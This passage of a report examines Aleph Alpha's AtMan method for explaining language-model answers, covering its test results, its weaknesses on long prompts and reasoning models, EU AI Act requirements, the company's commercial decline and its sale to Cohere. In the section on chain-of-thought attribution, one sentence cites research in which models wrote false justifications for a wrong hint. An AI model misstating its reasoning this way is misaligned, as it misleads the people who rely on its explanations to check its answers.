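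| Method | Faithfulness: images (vision transformer) | Faithfulness: film reviews (LLaMA 2-7b) | Faithfulness: Wikipedia (LLaMA 2-7b) | Top token / overlap: SQuAD v2 (Mixtral 8x7b) | Top token / overlap: SQuAD v2 (Flan-T5-XL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 / 0.09 | 0.03 / 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 / 0.44 | 0.10 / 0.16 |
| AtMan | 0.70 | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.86 / 0.83 | 0.88 / 0.80 |
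| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 / 0.72 | 0.94 / 0.84 |

AtMan did slightly worse than random when the model had to classify film reviews. When the model had to predict the next word in Wikipedia text, AtMan beat random but reached less than a third of AttnLRP's score. It did much better on question answering, and on Mixtral it overlapped with the marked answers more than any other method tested.

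This result is fairly favourable for Aleph Alpha, whose customers mostly wanted answers from documents. But the question-answering scores again measure agreement with people. Achtibat and colleagues also used only questions the models had answered correctly, so the results don't show what AtMan highlights when a model misreads a passage.

The faithfulness scores also need some caution. The developers of a competing method produced them, although they did tune AtMan's settings on part of the data. Replacing words can also produce unnatural text that a model reacts to oddly, as *From Plausible to Actionable* warns. AttnLRP is not a final standard either, since *Revisiting LRP* argues that methods in its family overlook positional encoding, which represents the order of the tokens in a transformer.

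Deiseroth, one of AtMan's developers, suggested in 2023 that the method's explanations could also help improve models, but said the team still had to check this. He returned to the method in 2026 with AtManRL.

### Long prompts

Explanations matter most for documents that are too long to reread, and attribution gets worse as prompts get longer. Zhang and colleagues hid a made-up password in a long, irrelevant text and asked the model for it. Only the instructions, the sentence with the password and the question should matter, so a good attribution method should give them nearly all of the total score.

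On Mistral-7B, AtMan gave them 20 percent of the total in a prompt of about 1,000 tokens, 13 percent at 3,000, 7 percent at 5,000 and 3 percent at 10,000. The results were almost the same for a version of Qwen trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The other existing methods failed similarly. The researchers' own method, which learns how much extra attention to each token makes the answer more likely, fell from 45 to 15 percent on Mistral.

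These percentages may make AtMan look worse than it is in use, because thousands of tiny scores can add up to a large share even if the right passage stands out. In a test closer to practice, from the same paper, Zhang and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring tokens from long documents and had models answer questions from what was left. With 10 percent of the tokens deleted using AtMan's ranking, Qwen3-14B answered 82 percent of the questions correctly. With 90 percent deleted, it answered 54 percent correctly using AtMan's ranking, 65 percent using the researchers' method and 4 percent with no ranking. AtMan therefore finds many of the words that matter in a long text, but misses too many for a user to treat the unmarked parts as irrelevant.

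### Models that reason before they answer

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before the answer, and much of the prompt's influence passes through those steps. Suppose one sentence in a prompt fully determines a reasoning step, and the answer depends 90 percent on that step and 10 percent on a second sentence in the prompt. Attribution directly from the answer to the prompt would credit only the second sentence and miss the first, which mattered most.

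Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this by scoring the influence of every earlier token, including those the model wrote itself. They set negative scores to zero and scale the rest so that the influences on each generated token add up to one. If the matrix $A$ contains these direct influences, the total influence is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

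where $A^2$ covers influence that passes through one intermediate token, $A^3$ through two, and so on. In the example, the sentence behind the reasoning step now gets its 90 percent.

Walker and Ewetz tried this on maths problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, and measured the proportion of necessary sentences that received roughly their fair share of the credit. For a simple method that blanks out one sentence at a time, that proportion rose from 19–26 percent to 42–44 percent, depending on the model. They did not test AtMan, but it would probably have the same gap if a user looked only at the scores for the prompt. When AtMan suppresses a figure in the prompt, the model can still use any copy of that figure in the written reasoning.

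*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) traces each step a model writes to the steps before it. The method removes one sentence or step at a time and measures how the probability of every later step changes. On four reasoning models and five datasets, it was more faithful than the alternatives they tried. But it covers only the reasoning that the model writes down. Wei and colleagues cite research in which models given a wrong hint wrote elaborate false justifications for it. A trace can therefore correctly show that a written step influenced the answer even when that step misstates why the model reached its conclusion.

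## Whether explainability set Aleph Alpha apart

Even with these limits, the method could have won customers if competitors had nothing like it. When Explain came out in April 2023, that was largely true of the big American suppliers. OpenAI sold GPT-4 through a chatbot and a programming interface, and neither showed which words of a prompt had produced an answer. Andrulis's claim two months later that Aleph Alpha was the only option on the market was reasonably accurate on this narrow point.

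### What American companies offered

Input attribution was already well established in the United States. Integrated gradients, LIME and SHAP, three older alternatives to AtMan, came from Google and the University of Washington. Google had offered attribution scores to its cloud customers since 2019 and Amazon since 2020, but for models that predict a number or a category, such as a borrower's risk of default. Aleph Alpha was new in offering such scores with a large language model it sold, without doubling the memory needed to run it.

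Others could copy AtMan fairly easily, because Deiseroth and colleagues had already published the method and tested it on an open model. After Meta released the weights of LLaMA 2 for commercial use in July 2023, a customer with capable engineers could run an American model on its own servers and add AtMan to it, as Achtibat and colleagues later did for their tests.

AtMan has to change the attention scores in every layer, so customers can't use it on a closed model that they reach only through an interface. OpenAI could have built it into GPT-4. As a crude substitute, customers can delete a sentence from the prompt, ask again and see whether the answer changes. This works with any supplier's model, but it loses AtMan's advantage of leaving the text intact.

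American companies mostly used citations instead to make answers checkable. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot began citing web pages in footnotes. In January 2025, Anthropic added a function that cites the exact sentences supporting a claim in a customer's documents, and OpenAI and Google also offer citations to files or search results. A citation still doesn't show what the model relied on, but for the official in Andrulis's argument, the difference is often small. If a model misreads the notice period in an employment contract, a citation and an AtMan score would both lead the reader to the clause, where they would find the mistake. Attribution still has an advantage when something the user didn't think of, such as an applicant's gender, has affected the answer.

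Interpretability research goes further into the model than AtMan does. In March 2025 Anthropic published a study that traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found an internal representation of Texas between "Dallas" and the answer, "Austin". When they replaced it with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The model learned in training that Dallas is in Texas, so attributing its answer to parts of the prompt can't reveal this step. But the method gave the researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a short prompt took hours of work, so a bank clerk could not use the method as they could use Explain.

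Aleph Alpha has a better claim to have led on disclosure. Tech Europe's *Jonas Andrulis*, a speaker's biography for a conference in June 2026, credits him with making the company the most transparent commercial provider of AI models worldwide, "according to Stanford". This presumably refers to the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, for which 14 developers reported on 100 points about their models. Aleph Alpha scored above OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But the index measures what a company reveals about how it builds and distributes a model, not whether a user can trace an answer.

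Later transparency scores also show no clear divide between European and American companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers 13 companies, but not Aleph Alpha. IBM scored 95, while France's Mistral fell from 55 to 18, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*.

### What the AI Act requires

Aleph Alpha told customers to expect a European law requiring explainability and traceability. The AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, only partly matches that prediction.

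Article 13 comes closest, requiring providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. High-risk uses include assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding on public benefits, which are the kind of work Andrulis had in mind. The instructions for use must also describe, "where applicable", what the system can do to help explain its output. That qualifier allows for systems that can't help explain their output, and the article doesn't prescribe a method. A provider could offer attribution scores to help show that it complies, but would still have to document the system's accuracy, known risks and human oversight arrangements.

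Article 86 gives individuals a right to an explanation. If a bank refuses someone a loan based on a high-risk system's output, that person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The bank, not the model's supplier, must provide it. Attribution scores could help the bank work out what mattered, but few applicants could make sense of a list of 30 numbers, and the list doesn't show how the loan officer used the output.

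A court ruling on a similar right in data protection law gives some idea of what would be enough. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract after an automated credit check, and in February 2025 the European Court of Justice held that a complex formula does not count as an explanation. It suggested that a company could instead tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. This favours perturbation methods in general, which change an input and compare the results. But a bank can do this without AtMan or access to the model's internals, by entering a higher income and running the assessment again.

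Article 53 requires suppliers of general-purpose models such as Luminous to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. It does not require them to show how a model reached an output. In May 2023 Andrulis objected to both the training summary and the interpretability clause in the draft. Legislators kept the summary but dropped the interpretability clause, the only one of the two requirements that AtMan might have helped to meet.

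The Act's timing also did not help Aleph Alpha. Article 53 has applied since August 2025, though models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Article 13 was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027 for uses such as lending. Even the original date was ten months after Andrulis stepped down. While he ran the company, the Act could help it sell explainability only to customers who were preparing early, and he had told parliament that some were.

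### What buyers and investors wanted

When HPE's venture capital arm joined a funding round of more than $500 million in November 2023, Hotard (2023) wrote in *Sovereign and trustworthy AI is at the core* that HPE appreciated Luminous as a model designed for trustworthiness, traceability and sovereignty. Traceability was therefore one of HPE's reasons for investing, but not the only one. Hotard also praised the model's performance and efficiency, Aleph Alpha trained Luminous on an HPE supercomputer, and HPE had made Luminous the first model in its AI cloud service.

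In the one customer project Hotard describes, a federal agency was using Luminous to analyse, summarise and write documents critical for national security, on a private system on its own premises. The benefit Hotard names is that confidential data stay private. Hotard doesn't mention AtMan here, although it works best on summaries and this would have been an obvious place to mention it.

There is little evidence that other public customers chose the company for explainability. Heidelberg introduced its chatbot six months before Explain existed, so the city can't have bought it for AtMan's scores, though it may well have valued the citations. In July 2024 Aleph Alpha announced that state employees in Baden-Württemberg would use its system to manage files, search documents and write emails. Bergen reported that the state ran one part of the system on Aleph Alpha's model and another on a model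 from Mistral. Mistral did not make attribution its selling point. Aleph Alpha could in principle have applied AtMan to a Mistral model with public weights, but the arrangement suggests that the state cared more about what the whole system could do than about having a model built to be explained.

According to Bergen's figures, Aleph Alpha projected €5.9 million in sales for 2023 but took in less than €1 million. By September 2024 it had about €20 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its continuing contracts, and still did nearly all of its business in Germany. It had told investors to expect total revenue of €20 million for 2024 and €70 million for 2025.

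This rapid growth is weak evidence of demand for explanations. Customers bought Explain together with a model, so sales figures can't show what the explanations were worth to them. Part of the 2023 funding round also consisted of revenue guarantees from investors, so some customers may have been buying because they had promised to.

### The turn to PhariaAI

In late August 2024 Aleph Alpha stopped trying to outperform the models of companies such as OpenAI and Meta. Its main product was now PhariaAI, an "operating system for generative AI" that also ran rivals' models. The company kept developing its own models but no longer relied on them commercially.

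Andrulis told Bergen that the world had changed, and that a European language model alone was "not sufficient as a business model" and did not justify the investment. A year earlier he had presented Luminous as the only explainable model on the market. If customers had been willing to pay much more for explainability, he would have had a good reason to keep investing in the model. But the company had several other problems, so customers may still have cared about explainability to some extent.

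One was money, since only €110 million of the 2023 round was equity. Another €300 million was a ten-year research grant from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, set up by the billionaire behind the retailer Schwarz Group, and the guarantees made up the rest. A month later Mistral raised €385 million to build language models, and by June 2024 it was valued at $6 billion. Andrulis blamed industry consolidation and the cost of computing power.

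Luminous also fell behind. Mistral released several new models in the months after its funding round, while Luminous received no notable updates, and German media reported product delays and customer complaints. This probably hurt the case for explainability more than anything else. An explanation adds little to an answer that isn't good enough to use, so even customers who want to trace answers may prefer a better model that cites its sources.

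People close to the company blamed slow decisions, and Andrulis agreed it should be moving faster. Thomas Odenwald, a former vice president, thought German businesses were also slow to decide and reluctant to take risks. Andrulis nevertheless concentrated on German customers, while some colleagues wanted to expand abroad. The company also turned down a financing offer from the chipmaker Intel in favour of mainly domestic investors. The German-speaking countries account for less than a third of Europe's expected spending on computing and software, according to the market research firm IDC. Andrulis said the company would expand eventually but could not disappoint its German partners.

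Several prominent American start-ups gave up similar ambitions around the same time, when their founders left for Microsoft, Google or Amazon. They had not based their businesses on explainability, so its commercial weakness can't be the general reason smaller companies gave up. Mistral grew much faster than Aleph Alpha without making attribution its selling point, so European customers evidently did not insist on it. Ludwig Ensthaler, Aleph Alpha's first investor, still thought in 2024 that the company was in the best position to serve businesses in Germany, but he named data privacy and regulation as their needs.

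### The agreed sale to Cohere

When Andrulis stepped down in October 2025, Aleph Alpha announced that he would continue to support the team "with full energy" as chairman. By January he was telling the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* "I'm out", and the newspaper reported that the company had pushed him out, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. He declined to comment on the new management. That month the company announced that it would cut 50 of its 350 jobs to concentrate on areas with more growth potential, according to Eurofound. Andrulis remained the largest shareholder with 28 percent, but the Schwarz Group was adding Bosch's stake to its own, according to heise's *Schwarz Group secures more power at Aleph Alpha*. These accounts are about control and commercial direction, and none mentions a dispute over explainability.

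Cohere agreed to buy Aleph Alpha on 24 April 2026. Mukherjee and Ersen reported for Reuters that the Canadian company wanted to sell more to governments and businesses in Europe's highly regulated markets. Its chief financial officer promised to use European infrastructure and meet Europe's sovereignty requirements. Cohere's shareholders were to receive about 90 percent of the combined company. A source told The Decoder that Aleph Alpha's contracts with Germany's digital ministry and Baden-Württemberg were a major draw.

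The companies signed the merger agreement on 16 September. Cohere (2026) announced it as the "First Transatlantic Sovereign AI Solution". Regulators still had to approve the deal then, and neither company appears to have announced its completion since. Tech Europe's biography was therefore premature in June when it described Aleph Alpha as acquired.

By then, governments were willing to pay for sovereignty. The German government plans to be an anchor customer of the merged company and to give sovereign AI priority in public procurement. The deal came with no comparable promise for explainable AI. But this kind of sovereignty is narrower than the independence from foreign suppliers that Andrulis wanted in 2022, because data can stay on German servers while the owners of a Toronto company hold most of the shares.

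Aleph Alpha is still working on the problem that Explain was meant to solve. Deutscher mentions its recent research on preventing hallucinations in systems that answer from retrieved documents, and reports that its engineers build custom benchmarks for customers to verify that models work as expected. Benchmarks offer a different basis for trust than a trace does, because they measure how often a model gets a certain task right, while a trace is supposed to help the user with a single answer.

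In October 2026 the company released Kolibri, a reasoning model with open weights. LeMagIT's *Kolibri* (2026) lists its advantages as specialisation in German, compliance with European law and some efficiency on distributed infrastructure, but does not rate it as the most capable model of its kind. LKZ's *Aleph Alpha* (2026) presents it as a specialised model for public administration and industry, under the slogan "sovereign AI made in Germany". Neither description mentions attribution, and it is unclear whether Aleph Alpha supplies a tool for it. Customers who have the weights can apply AtMan or a newer method themselves. Because Kolibri writes out reasoning steps before it answers, they would also have to trace those steps.

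### CNTR and Andrulis's views in 2026

Andrulis's emphasis was shifting before the new company existed. *Jonas Andrulis*, a page from the organisers of DLD, a Munich technology conference, summarises his January 2026 talk there. He argued that AI was becoming a question of ecosystems, reliability and human collaboration instead of a race for ever-larger language models.

He founded CNTR the following month, with the consultancy Roland Berger as its only investor. In Roland Berger's *Jonas Andrulis launches new AI startup* (2026), he said that many companies were not getting the productivity gains they expected from AI. He said the cause was often that companies had not connected the systems to their operations and decisions, rather than the technology itself. In Roland Berger's *Jonas Andrulis introduces CNTR and appoints former Apple researcher as CTO* (2026), he objected that most AI systems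 are built to replace people and reduce them to "temporary gap-fillers". He called this a dead end that put companies' teams and culture at risk. His announced topic for the Web Summit in Lisbon in November was again collaborative AI and missing productivity gains.

Tech Europe's biography calls CNTR's approach a "fundamentally different AI paradigm" because it does not replace human expertise with automation. That may distinguish CNTR from some competitors, but the idea was not new for Andrulis in 2026. He already insisted in 2023 that a person had to make the decision.

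His reasons have changed more. In 2023 he based his case on responsibility, but in the two CNTR announcements he bases it on productivity, expertise and company culture. Responsibility comes up only briefly, when Stefan Schaible of Roland Berger, also CNTR's chief operating officer, lists "responsibilities" among the business realities that industrial AI fails to understand.

The technical means are different too. CNTR's product is supposed to work with whatever technology a customer already has, and its chief technology officer, Alejandro Molina, sees language models as increasingly a commodity. It can't depend on AtMan, since some customers will use closed models. Clarifying questions work with any model that can hold a conversation.

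Clarifying questions also prevent a different kind of error, one caused by missing information. Suppose an employee asks an agent for the notice period in an employment contract. A good agent would ask whether probation has ended, and so avoid a wrong answer that a trace could at best have helped someone find later. But suppose the employee asks for the notice period after five years of employment, and the agent misreads the clause and gives the period for probation. Nothing in the request would prompt a clarifying question, so the person who has to sign the notice letter still needs a way to check the answer.
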